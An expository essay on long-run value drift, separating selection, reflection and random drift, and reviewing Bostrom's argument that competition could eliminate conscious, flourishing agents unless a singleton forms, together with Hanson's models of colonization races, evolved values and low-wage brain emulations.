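# Competitive Selection and Reflection as Sources of Future Value Drift

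## How values change through selection, reflection and chance

Value drift is cumulative change over time, from any cause, in the values that guide a society or its successors. Successors are those who will later hold power and make choices, whether they are human descendants, minds that run on computers, or AI systems. In an entry on the forum LessWrong, Dakara uses the term more narrowly for changes, often unintended, in the goals of a single person or AI system. The wider sense covers whole populations and includes changes for better or worse, so it applies both to the abolition of slavery and to any return of it.

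Value drift draws attention partly because some writers suspect it will lead somewhere bad. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), argues that unchecked competition could spread values that help their holders survive and multiply, whether or not those values are good. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks make similar arguments, though the three disagree about what to do. Their arguments mostly concern selection, which is easily mistaken for other causes of drift.

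Selection is change in which values are common because their holders grow, spread or win more than others do. Reflection is change of values through reasons, evidence, imagination and argument that the person changing could endorse. Random drift is change with no direction, from copying errors, fashion or chance. (Hanson's phrase "cultural drift" means something else, the movement of cultures away from adaptive values once selection among them has weakened.)

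### One change, several possible causes

Suppose most people in a society rank leisure above work, and a few generations later most rank work above leisure. Selection could cause this change without anyone changing their mind. Families that value work save more, buy more land and raise more children. The children take after their parents, and families that value leisure become a smaller share of the population. Bostrom describes an extreme end point, a world where non-stop drudgery is the fittest way of life and few or no "eudaemonic agents" remain. He uses this term for conscious beings that still do things worth doing for their own sake.

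Reflection would feel quite different to the people going through it. They would try long holidays and long projects, notice how each makes them feel, and argue about it with friends who disagree. Some would decide that they had undervalued the satisfaction of making something well. This counts as reflection because a person who learned exactly how her mind had changed could still approve of the change. She could also be wrong, since people can reflect on bad evidence and end up further from the truth than they began.

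Or perhaps a few admired people happened to be workaholics, and others copied their attitude as they might copy a fashion. In *Random drift and culture change* (2004), Bentley, Hahn and Shennan modelled this kind of change. At each step a new set of individuals replaces the old one, and each newcomer copies the name, motif or habit of someone picked at random, except for a small fraction who invent a new one. No variant is better than any other, yet a few become very popular while most vanish, and nobody can predict which. The resulting pattern of popularity fitted American first names, the decoration on pottery from Neolithic settlements in western Germany, and patent citations. Hahn and Bentley had already found the same pattern in baby names from every decade of the twentieth century in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (2003).

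The random-copying model's fit is fairly weak evidence about how parents chose names, since other processes can produce a similar curve. A work ethic, unlike a name, also affects how its holders fare. The model is more useful as a baseline. Anyone who claims that selection or reflection spread a value ought to show that random copying would not have spread it as much.

If people copy values at random and nobody invents new ones, a value that 1% of people hold has an expected share of 1% at every later date, because random copying favors no value. Eventually everyone must hold the same value, so the 1% value has a 1% chance of taking over and otherwise dies out. This is very slow in a large population, taking on the order of as many rounds of copying as there are people. Most random drift therefore probably happens where a small group sets the example for everyone else.

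Persuasion can belong to selection or to reflection, depending on how it works. If an employers' association pays for twenty years of films about heroic toil, its values spread by selection, because they spread through its spending and the same budget might have worked as well for the opposite message. A colleague who points to mutual friends who have been miserable since they retired gives a reason that her listener can check and reject, and changing one's mind for such a reason is reflection. An entry on cultural evolution in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several habits that let a message spread whatever its merits: people copy the prestigious, conform to the majority, and pick up emotionally striking information more readily than dull information. Much actual persuasion mixes selection and reflection, as when a famous preacher makes a good argument.

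A survey at the end of the period would give the same result under all of these histories, but other evidence might distinguish them. If differences in family size caused the change, individuals kept their views while the mix of families changed. If people reflected, individuals changed their minds and can give reasons that do not depend on what their neighbours think. If the change was due to chance, similar societies nearby should have changed in other directions. Anthropologists have long modelled such causes separately. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) distinguishes the natural selection of cultural variants from biased copying and from "guided variation", in which people modify what they inherited through their own learning and pass on the result. Guided variation is the closest of these to reflection, though it also includes trial and error.

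### Selection step by step

Biologists and philosophers still argue over the exact conditions for selection. The best-known statement is by the biologist Richard Lewontin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* covers both it and its critics. Lewontin's conditions are that individuals differ, that the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. Applied to values instead of bodily traits, the conditions are that people hold different values, that they pass them on, and that the holders of some values grow or spread faster than the holders of others. If the cycle repeats often enough, the faster-growing values become common.

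The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a value may not spread even if the people who hold it have the most children and children generally take after their parents. Industrious families might have the most children, for example, but industry might still fail to spread if the children of the largest industrious families rebel. Selection favors a value when the people who leave the most heirs pass it on to them. The population also changes if two types leave equal numbers of offspring but one reproduces twice as fast. Where a type does better the rarer it is, selection produces a stable mixture instead of a single winner. In a mostly industrious society, for instance, entertainers might earn a very good living because they are few.

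A value can spread in at least three ways, the simplest of which is for its holders to multiply. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees high fertility as a divine blessing. He attributes the sect's growth to its high birth rate, an average of nine children per woman.

People may also copy the values of those who succeed. If hard-working families grow rich, neighbours who care about money or standing imitate them, and the value spreads beyond those families. Values can spread much faster this way than through inheritance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that culture changes more quickly when people learn from their peers than when they learn only from their parents.

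Some people change their conduct early because they expect to lose otherwise. First Things' *Does Economic Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* describes a market where one firm cuts its costs by using child labour. Its rivals follow, even where their owners think the practice wrong, because otherwise they might go out of business. Expecting to fail is enough to make them follow, even if no firm has failed. The owners are trying to keep up, and most would prefer that nobody had to, so their conduct changes before their values do. The economist Andrei Shleifer, whose argument the article discusses, treats ethical behaviour as a normal good, one that people choose more of as they grow richer. On that assumption, a hard-pressed owner behaves less ethically without ceasing to care about ethics, and might behave better again when business improves. The owner's successors, who grew up with the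 practice, might not see anything wrong with it.

In real cases, displacement and conversion happen together. For example, Guive Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the spread of farming forced hunter-gatherers to "migrate, die, or adopt agriculture themselves".

### How a small advantage adds up

An invented example shows how small an advantage can be enough; the figures are purely illustrative and come from no source. Group A prizes work. It starts with 1% of a society's resources and grows 3.0% a year. Group B prizes leisure, holds the other 99% and grows 2.5% a year. The convenient quantity is the odds, A's resources divided by B's, which start at 1/99. Every year A's resources multiply by 1.03 and B's by 1.025, so the odds multiply by 1.03/1.025, or about 1.0049. A holds half of everything when the odds reach 1:

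(1.03/1.025)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.025) ≈ 944 years.

| Year | A's share | B's resources compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 12 times |
| 500 | 10% | 230,000 times |
| 944 | 50% | 13 billion times |
| 1,889 | 99% | about 1.8 × 10^20 times |

Hardly anyone would notice the change in shares during the first century. B keeps growing, so its members may never feel a loss, even as its share shrinks towards zero. The falling share matters to the extent that influence depends on share, as it does when groups bid against each other for land or offices. The growth in the right-hand column is unrealistic, since no economy on one planet grows 13 billion times over. But if crowding cut both groups' yearly multipliers by the same proportion, the shares would follow the same path. If total resources were fixed, B would also shrink in absolute terms.

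The example also assumes that everyone in A passes on A's values perfectly. If 0.5% of A's resources went each year to heirs who preferred leisure, A's multiplier would fall to 1.03 × 0.995, a little under 1.025, and its share would stop rising. Okasha would say that selection is still at work in this case but faulty inheritance cancels it out. The example further assumes that hard work gives the same advantage for nine centuries. Assadi thinks technology now changes so fast that a practice rarely stays advantageous long enough to take over, which is one reason the modern world seems shaped more by choice and imitation than by selection. He expects selection to become more influential again if technological change slows down or stops.

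Faster reproduction would have a similar effect. If each step took a day instead of a year, A would reach half in about 944 days, or just over two and a half years. Growth of 3% a day means doubling roughly every 23 days. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads (minds run on computers by copying the structure of particular human brains) could double in days or less, because a copy wouldn't need to grow up. Nobody has made an upload, so the daily case is hypothetical.

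### Fitness and goodness

Fitness is the tendency of a trait or value to become more common in a given environment, and is not a measure of worth. Because fitness depends on the environment, a change in the price of land can quickly make a value less fit without making it any worse. Bostrom reports that university-educated women have 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, but few people would consider this an argument against university education.

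Two equally fit values can also differ greatly in worth. Assadi suggests that competition among digital minds might produce workers with more commitment to their work, more joy in it, or more fear of underperforming. If joy and fear raise output by the same amount, selection favors neither, and a joyful workforce is as likely to result as a frightened one.

Calling an outcome a success tends to hide the gap between what spreads and what is good. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) imagines a species that expands by squandering resources and destroying its competitors, and asks whether anyone would be happy to call that success. *Charles Darwin Economist* (The American Interest, 2011) describes a similar problem within a species. It credits Darwin with seeing that what helps an individual animal against its rivals is often bad for the species as a whole. It attributes this problem to the logic of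 competition itself, which more competition would not fix.

Still, goodness and fitness have often been correlated. Honesty helps people trade, and parents who love their children tend to raise more of them to adulthood. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, observes that competition has often come with a trend towards cooperation, in multicellular organisms as well as in human societies. Hanson gives a less comforting account of early humans in *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*. He argues that foragers developed norms of sharing and restraint that reduced destructive conflict, but that the stronger selection pressure was for skill at evading those norms. Both accounts could be true of the same people. How closely goodness and fitness are correlated depends on the environment, including who can punish whom and which behaviour is rewarded, so a correlation in one environment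 is limited evidence about the next.

### Guarding and deferring

Guarding means acting now to keep some present values from being lost. Someone guarding leisure might write holidays into a constitution or build AI systems instructed to protect them. Deferring means letting successors live by their own values, even values that people today would object to. Someone who defers might be sad about a future without holidays and still believe it isn't her place to prevent one.

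The cause of a change in values matters to both positions. If later generations came to value work over leisure by thinking about it with better evidence, a guardian who stopped them would have protected a mistake. The guardian loses that reason to hold back if people who valued leisure were simply outbred or outbid, since this would have happened even if leisure were the better choice. Those who defer to later generations face the problem of whose choice they are respecting. Successors who reason their way to a value have used their own judgement, whereas selection may simply have removed everyone who would have judged otherwise. Assadi adds that if competition has changed what people want, they cannot undo the change by later deciding to stop competing and choose the future freely, because they will already have the altered values when they choose.

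Some people on each side will think the cause of a value change doesn't matter. Someone who is certain that present values are correct has reason to resist any change to them, including one reached through careful thought. Someone else may hold that a value is fully a person's own once she lives by it and endorses it, however she acquired it, since most people got their values from parents they did not choose.

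## Bostrom's argument that competition could remove what makes life worth living

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that past progress gives us good grounds to expect evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, to keep going in a good direction. The history of life does show apparent progress. Simple replicators gave rise to animals with minds and eventually to people with language and science, and in the last few centuries human lifespans and output per worker have risen enormously. Bostrom has two replies to the view that this will continue.

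One reply is that life's record of success may be due to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life starts, it goes extinct before it produces intelligent observers. Observers on the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken run of success, just as they would if success were nearly certain everywhere. Because observers would find a successful past on either hypothesis, finding one isn't evidence for one over the other. Bostrom concludes that life's long record gives no support to optimism about its prospects.

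That may be too strong. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) later applied the same selection effect to a different argument, that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They found that how much the effect weakens this argument depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. On some theories, one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, which gives the optimistic hypothesis some support after all.

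Bostrom puts more weight on the other reply, that a trend can stop. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, future conditions may reward different things. He sets aside wars, plagues and other sudden catastrophes, and argues that even if intelligence and complexity keep increasing, everything we value could gradually disappear.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom doesn't number his premises, but one can set out the argument like this:

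1. Future minds will differ in how much they spend on things worth doing for their own sake, and they will mostly pass these dispositions on to their copies or children.
2. Dispositions that help minds gain resources and multiply will become more common, unless someone changes the conditions under which minds compete.
3. Consciousness, love, play and art may have been useful in the past, but this is little reason to expect them to be the fittest option under very different conditions.
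4. If they are not the fittest option, unchecked competition will eliminate eudaemonic agents or shrink their share of the world's resources towards zero.
5. Either outcome would be a disaster.
6. No acceptable measure could reliably keep fitter, non-eudaemonic agents from appearing, so anyone who wants to avert the disaster has to change what is fit.
7. Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could do this lastingly.

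Conclusion: if competition would by default favour non-eudaemonic agents, humanity can avoid disaster in the long run only by forming a singleton.

The conclusion is conditional, and Bostrom says we have no strong reason to accept or reject the condition. He wants readers to give up their confidence in progress and become agnostic.

### The outsourcers and the drudges

Two scenarios support the premise that what we value might not stay fit. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, some people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind's modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can do its accounts by renting time on an arithmetic module better than its own. Later it rents a language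 module as well, and finally an "executive" module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, much as some people today knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

If each upload stops doing the things that others do better, the result could be a world full of complex systems, none of them conscious, even if nobody wants that. Such a world would have great wealth but nobody to benefit from it. Bostrom compares these systems to companies and states, which most people assume have no consciousness beyond that of their members. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

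Bostrom acknowledges that minds of roughly human size might remain the most efficient unit, because a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both only with a matching executive. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology. It's also unclear that consciousness would disappear, because no settled theory of consciousness rules out that a language module serving a thousand clients could itself be conscious. The scenario therefore makes a rich world without conscious inhabitants conceivable, but gives little idea of how likely outsourcing is to lead there.

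In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but they no longer joke, fall in love, play games, do philosophy or enjoy their food. People do these things now because they inherited desires and abilities that were adaptive for their ancestors. In the future, the fittest life might consist entirely of dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

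### Why present comfort is weak evidence

Life in rich countries doesn't look much like this, since many people there have time for hobbies and incomes have risen for two centuries. Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their desires suit conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Couples often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, Bostrom would expect people to evolve preferences that fit modern conditions, such as a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control. Cultural change might produce such preferences sooner than genetic change.

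Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom put population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3%, rates at which average income doubles roughly every 35 years. Uploads could reverse this because they could copy themselves almost instantly, faster than any economy could grow. Income per upload would then fall until most could no longer afford to make copies. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

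Settling other planets would not help for long. Even if humanity expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the flow of new resources would grow only with the square of time. Between year 10 and year 100, that flow would grow a hundredfold, while a population that doubled just once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^27.

Still, poverty doesn't have to be joyless, since poor people sing and tell jokes. Bostrom notes that our Pleistocene ancestors already had many such "useless" habits, so the present disequilibrium can't explain them. A common explanation is costly signalling. A peacock with an enormous tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it, and a person who writes a good poem shows a quality of mind that is hard to fake. If future minds also need to advertise hidden qualities, art and play might survive as ways of doing so.

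Bostrom can't exclude this, but he doubts it for three reasons. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. Future minds may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make the poem unnecessary. Finally, a costly signal need not be worth anything in itself. For example, at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

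The point about auditors seems the most damaging of the three because it applies to any quality that others could inspect. But all three concern signalling, and play may be useful in other ways. For example, minds that try things for fun might be better at inventing, and competition would then favour some fun even if nobody was watching.

### Shrinking without dying out

One kind of agent can outcompete another in two senses. The losers may run out of resources and go extinct, which is the usual outcome in nature. Or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps falling, as happened to the group that valued leisure in the previous section's example.

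Bostrom thinks the second outcome would be a disaster too, because the fitter agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever against much more powerful neighbours. Even if they could, readers may disagree about how bad it would be for the eudaemonic agents' share of resources to shrink. If value adds up across lives, a community that ends up with a millionth of the reachable resources has lost almost all the value it could have had. Someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere would see a much smaller loss.

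Bostrom wants to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents have, regardless of their share of the whole. Half of an economy four times the size would give them twice as much as all of the original one, so he would welcome robots that own property and feel nothing if they enlarged the economy enough.

Bostrom also argues that being fitter would not make the joyless agents more deserving of the world's resources. He suspects that few people would openly claim it does, but that some half believe it, out of deference to nature or a feeling that might makes right. His counterexample is a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen has proved fitter, but its success isn't a good thing. This refutes the inference from fitness alone to merit, but it has less force against someone who admires the successors for another reason, such as their being conscious and glad to be alive.

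### Why a free market may not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that it would be enough for people who value eudaemonic lives to pay for such lives themselves. One might expect this to work because people can decide when to save and when to spend, which is why governments don't normally tax investment to make people consume more. In the same way, individuals might work efficiently for a while and then spend the proceeds on music and friendship.

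Property may not be secure, because powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize what others own or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Theft could go both ways, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owns, and most of the universe has no owner yet. The fastest colonizers could take it in a race like those Hanson has modelled.

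Eudaemonic values may also be lost because, over a very long time, some agents who hold them will change their preferences or have offspring with different ones. The number of eudaemonic agents will then fall unless at least as many others convert in the other direction. Bostrom suggests a partial remedy that he calls a safety pact. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could make a copy of itself and give the copy the power to reverse the change within a certain period if it judged the result worse. Because the copy would judge by the upload's earlier values, it might also reverse a change that was an improvement.

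The last problem is free riding. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each knows that her contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends her money on something else, and the eudaemonic agents disappear even though everyone would have preferred to preserve them through a common fund. This applies only to people's wish that such lives exist in general, because a person who wants a good life for herself still has good reason to pay for it.

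### Changing what is fit

One remedy would be to stop non-eudaemonic variants from arising. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, since uploads could verify each copy several times before running it and use error-correcting codes to make accidental changes extremely rare. But new kinds of agent can also arise when minds recombine modules, add abilities, grow up or pick up new ideas. Bostrom thinks preventing all of this might require a static society that bans experiments and enhancement, which he finds undesirable in itself.

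Bostrom argues that prevention would also come too late, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to gain an advantage. He sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He therefore rejects prevention as the main strategy, though he would keep it for clear cases, such as laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

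The alternative is to change which agents do well, which laws and institutions already affect. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be inefficient, because by assumption many tasks are done best that way. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the largest returns. He denies that this would amount to helping the weak, since the rules of a society partly determine who counts as strong. He does not want to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because protecting some niche where they thrive would be enough.

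The tax might not have to be large. In the same example, a yearly tax of just under 0.5% on the resources of the group that valued work would stop its share from rising. But if a neighboring country has no such tax, it keeps the faster growth that the taxing country has given up. Its share of the two countries' combined resources then rises, just as the group's share did without the tax, so selection acts between countries instead of between individuals.

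Bostrom believes that only a singleton could control evolution, because a smaller power that sacrificed productivity for eudaemonic activities would lose ground to powers that did not, until it gave up its policy or became marginal. It might foresee this and give up the policy early. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it would not lose ground by being less productive than it could be.

### Does it take a singleton?

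*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a single agency at the highest level that can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. So could a moral code, if it required its followers to favour one another and the advantages of joining led everyone to adopt it. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

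A passage in the 2004 paper makes the need for a singleton less clear. Bostrom imagines a general war over resources and says it is not at all clear that the less efficient kind of agent would eventually die out, as ecology suggests. Unlike plants and animals, these agents can form alliances, and they are unlikely to divide neatly into eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic camps. With mind-scanning and ways to control their own motives, they might be able to prove that they had joined a coalition permanently. Rival coalitions would bargain for the support of those who had not yet joined. Some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the eventual winner, and they would be safe forever because the winner could not betray them afterwards.

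This weakens the premise that less efficient agents must lose, since an agent whose support others need can survive without being the most productive. It doesn't show that most eudaemonic agents would survive. They might arrive late or have little to offer, and the war would be very destructive.

Bostrom answers that the winning coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, and that it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war. But if every stable alliance that can enforce basic rules worldwide counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton could control evolution" is close to true by definition. The claim implies that the solution has to be global and lasting, but gives little indication of what institution would provide it.

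On a narrower reading, the claim is stronger, and Bostrom has not proved it. If agents can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, several independent powers might also bind themselves to a treaty that taxed outsourcing and left everything else to each of them. Signatories could then gain nothing by dropping their protections, even though no single agency controlled taxes and territory in general. The treaty would need to cover every serious competitor, including new ones, and someone would have to verify compliance. Bostrom could fairly reply that a treaty with so much power over its members is nearly a singleton, but the difference still matters to anyone who fears a world with a single ruler.

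Bostrom shares that fear. The 2004 paper ends by warning that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. He adds that even if a singleton is the only way to avoid catastrophe, which policies to promote now remains a separate question.

*What is a Singleton?* notes that when a state adopts a ruinous system today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. Bostrom says that none of these checks would operate on a bad singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. So a lack of rivals would let a singleton protect uncompetitive but valuable ways of life, but would also make its mistakes harder to correct. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce this risk by keeping a variety of societies within it. He also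 thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, though this does not imply that it would be good.

### What he kept and changed later

Bostrom returned to these worries in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on "multipolar" scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, defines these as situations in which no single agent takes over the world. The next part, *Superintelligence 18*, shows that he kept most of the 2004 argument. Artificial minds may hand over more and more of their thinking, they may lose consciousness if it doesn't help them earn wages, and good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances. He now compared the uninhabited society to a Disneyland with no children.

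The book is less definite about drudgery. Bostrom asks whether brain emulations that worked all the time might enjoy it. Employers would probably select minds that like work, happiness might make workers more productive, and emulations would not suffer injuries. A world of constant work might then be fairly happy, though still without most of the activities he listed in 2004.

Bostrom also raised new worries. Employers might find it convenient to copy an emulation for a short task and then switch the copy off, in a sense killing a person. Biological humans might scrape by on their savings, too poor to afford the medicines and other technologies around them. *Superintelligence 18* disputes how likely that poverty is, because people with some capital would do quite well unless others took most of their property or their population grew enormously. Bostrom then asked whether a multipolar world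 might later become a singleton.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from the opposite case, in which people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and the problem is how to find meaning in life when nobody needs one's efforts. Because the book assumes this outcome, it leaves open whether competition would allow it.

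## Hanson on what competition selects for and why he fears stopping it

Like Bostrom, Robin Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, and he expects competition to shape what they want. Bostrom sees this as a possible disaster that only a singleton could lastingly prevent, but Hanson thinks that such lives could still be happy, and that the harms of a government strong enough to stop evolution would outweigh the benefits.

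### A race for empty stars

Bostrom worried that the fastest colonizers would take the unowned universe. Hanson (1998) had modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", craft that can each start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony from the resources there. The colony later launches its own seeds towards oases farther out, but many break down or hit dust on the way.

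Each colony chooses how long to stay before launching, how far its seeds fly, how fast they go and how well to harden them against damage. A colony that stays longer can afford more seeds but leaves later, while faster or harder seeds cost more, so it can launch fewer of them. If the oases ahead are empty, the number of daughter colonies it can expect is

G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it has available for launching when it leaves, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time from one landing to the next. Colonists at the very front are then those whose choices

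maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Colonies at the front advance as fast as they can without dying out. At a stable front, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony. If colonies there regularly left more than one surviving daughter, some colony could trade part of that growth for speed, perhaps by launching earlier, and still leave more than one. Its descendants would pull ahead into empty space, multiply there, and become the new front. This could repeat until no colony had growth left to trade.

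Suppose two lineages send seeds ten light years at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. The first stays 100 years at each star and leaves ten daughter colonies. The second stays 60 years and leaves 1.1 on average. After 1,200 years, the first lineage has billions of colonies and the second has about four, but the second has travelled 150 light years and the first 100. The second lineage can therefore claim the stars ahead of it until a third, which stays at each star for slightly less time, overtakes it.

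A colony at the front has no resources to spare. If it spent a tenth of its resources on concerts, it would launch fewer seeds, and its line would shrink unless it stayed longer. Music could therefore disappear from the front even if nobody disliked it.

Hanson compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and then move on. In the model, those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the wave instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson thought such a wave might have passed through our region long ago and left the quiet sky and unused starlight that astronomers see.

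The result depends on several assumptions. Colonists must vary in their values and be free to act on them, the expansion must last long enough for selection to work, and technology must have stopped changing. Above all, nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land gets everything. When Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that other colonists nearby could enforce such rights, Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch people who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Ten years later, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. That allows for Bostrom's singleton, though it would probably have to form before the first colonists got out of reach.

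Selection may also be weaker behind the front. Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model. Another correspondent predicted that mutant "squatters" would settle behind the pioneers, which Hanson found plausible but had not modelled. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations. If settlers could travel much farther in one flight, selection would have few generations to act on. Most settled space would eventually lie behind the front, so the model is a better guide to the values of pioneers than to those of most future people.

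### Wanting descendants

Hanson also considered what selection favours when nobody is racing. In *Evolved Preferences*, a 1997 message, he discussed a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. They found that selection favours investors who are as patient as possible and who value wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling matters equally. Consider a bet that either triples an investor's money or wipes it out, with equal chances. The bet multiplies money by 1.5 on average, but someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has less than one chance in a thousand of having anything left. Careful investors therefore end up owning the market, whether or not anyone admires caution.

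In *On Evolved Values* (2021), on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted more broadly that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and consciously value having more descendants. He reasons that evolution has so far given humans a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand and that, as Bostrom also argued, no longer fit their conditions, whereas a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to get them almost anywhere. He finds few theoretical predictions more disturbing than this one, though he says he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird.

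The prediction covers artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and Hanson thinks it holds under very different institutions. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours those who please the mob. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it. This complicates Bostrom's plan to subsidize eudaemonic minds, because the subsidy would also reward minds that were merely good at qualifying for it. The government would have to keep distinguishing the two while selection made the second kind better at passing as eudaemonic.

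Hanson sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and it would work only until that civilization met aliens who had kept evolving. He also fears that a society clinging to its inherited values in a changing universe would slowly decay, and he concludes that stopping evolution isn't worth it. Part of this argument doesn't apply to Bostrom, who wants to steer evolution rather than end it, though a singleton that only steered would still need power over everyone.

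Hanson later softened the prediction. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. Future agents would know at some level that they wanted long-term influence, but in public they would profess more varied and attractive values, partly to show which allies they stood with. Their professed values might therefore be closer to ours than he had thought. This is reassuring only to the extent that those values affect what the agents do. Hanson expects the gap between words and deeds to be smaller where others can watch decisions closely.

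A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the desire for descendants could even decline. If one group wants descendants intensely but is bad at getting them, while another wants them only mildly but is very competent, the competent group takes over and the average desire falls. That seems right at first, but selection would later favour any members of the competent group who wanted descendants more, unless the desire made them less competent.

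### Copied minds on low wages

Hanson's most detailed forecast is his book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world economy run by emulations, or "ems". *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) describes the book's method as applying current social science to this scenario. As in Bostrom's forecast, easy copying pushes wages down to near subsistence. Ems work most of the time, mostly in virtual reality, and whole teams copy themselves together. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. Many run much faster than human brains, and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute notes that most ems would experience a thousand years in two ordinary years.

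Biological humans would earn no wages in this world but would live comfortably at its margins. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan reports that the two nearly agree on this once they clarify their terms. Humans would consume well above subsistence, while far more numerous intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, discusses a version of the forecast for AI systems not copied from brains.

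Hanson gives several reasons to think poor ems could have good lives. Subsistence for an em means being able to afford the computer it runs on, which need not involve hunger or cold, and virtual reality could make cheap surroundings luxurious. Ems would descend from some of the most capable human minds. Wages might also stay a little above subsistence, and one guess, in a comment under Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), is that 10% above would be typical. The reviewer thinks most ems in the scenario are comfortable enough that pity seems misplaced. He also suggests that Hanson may have had a utilitarian argument in mind, that a great many happy ems would be a great good.

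Some readers accept Hanson's forecast but not his evaluation of it. Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016) gives Hanson's ratings of several outcomes that Caplan asked him about. Hanson gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with decent chances of continuing further, and a 4.9 to the same outcome if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled that anyone could treat imminent human extinction as a minor drawback of progress. If ems are people and far outnumber humans, counting lives makes the difference between the two outcomes small. Caplan rejects that kind of counting, and more facts about ems would not settle the dispute.

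Another of Caplan's remarks points to a more damaging objection. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he complains that the book assumes ems are as human as its readers, although employers would choose robot-like people to copy. The evidence that ems would be happy comes mostly from humans, who have often enjoyed life with little. If employers select for output, each round of copying could make ems less like those humans. Happiness would last only where it helped with the work or at least didn't hinder it. So even if the first ems were cheerful, that would be weak evidence about ems many generations later.

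In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that his expertise in the book is on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. He was pleased that the blogger Scott Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims about this. He claims less expertise on side questions, such as how likely the scenario is.

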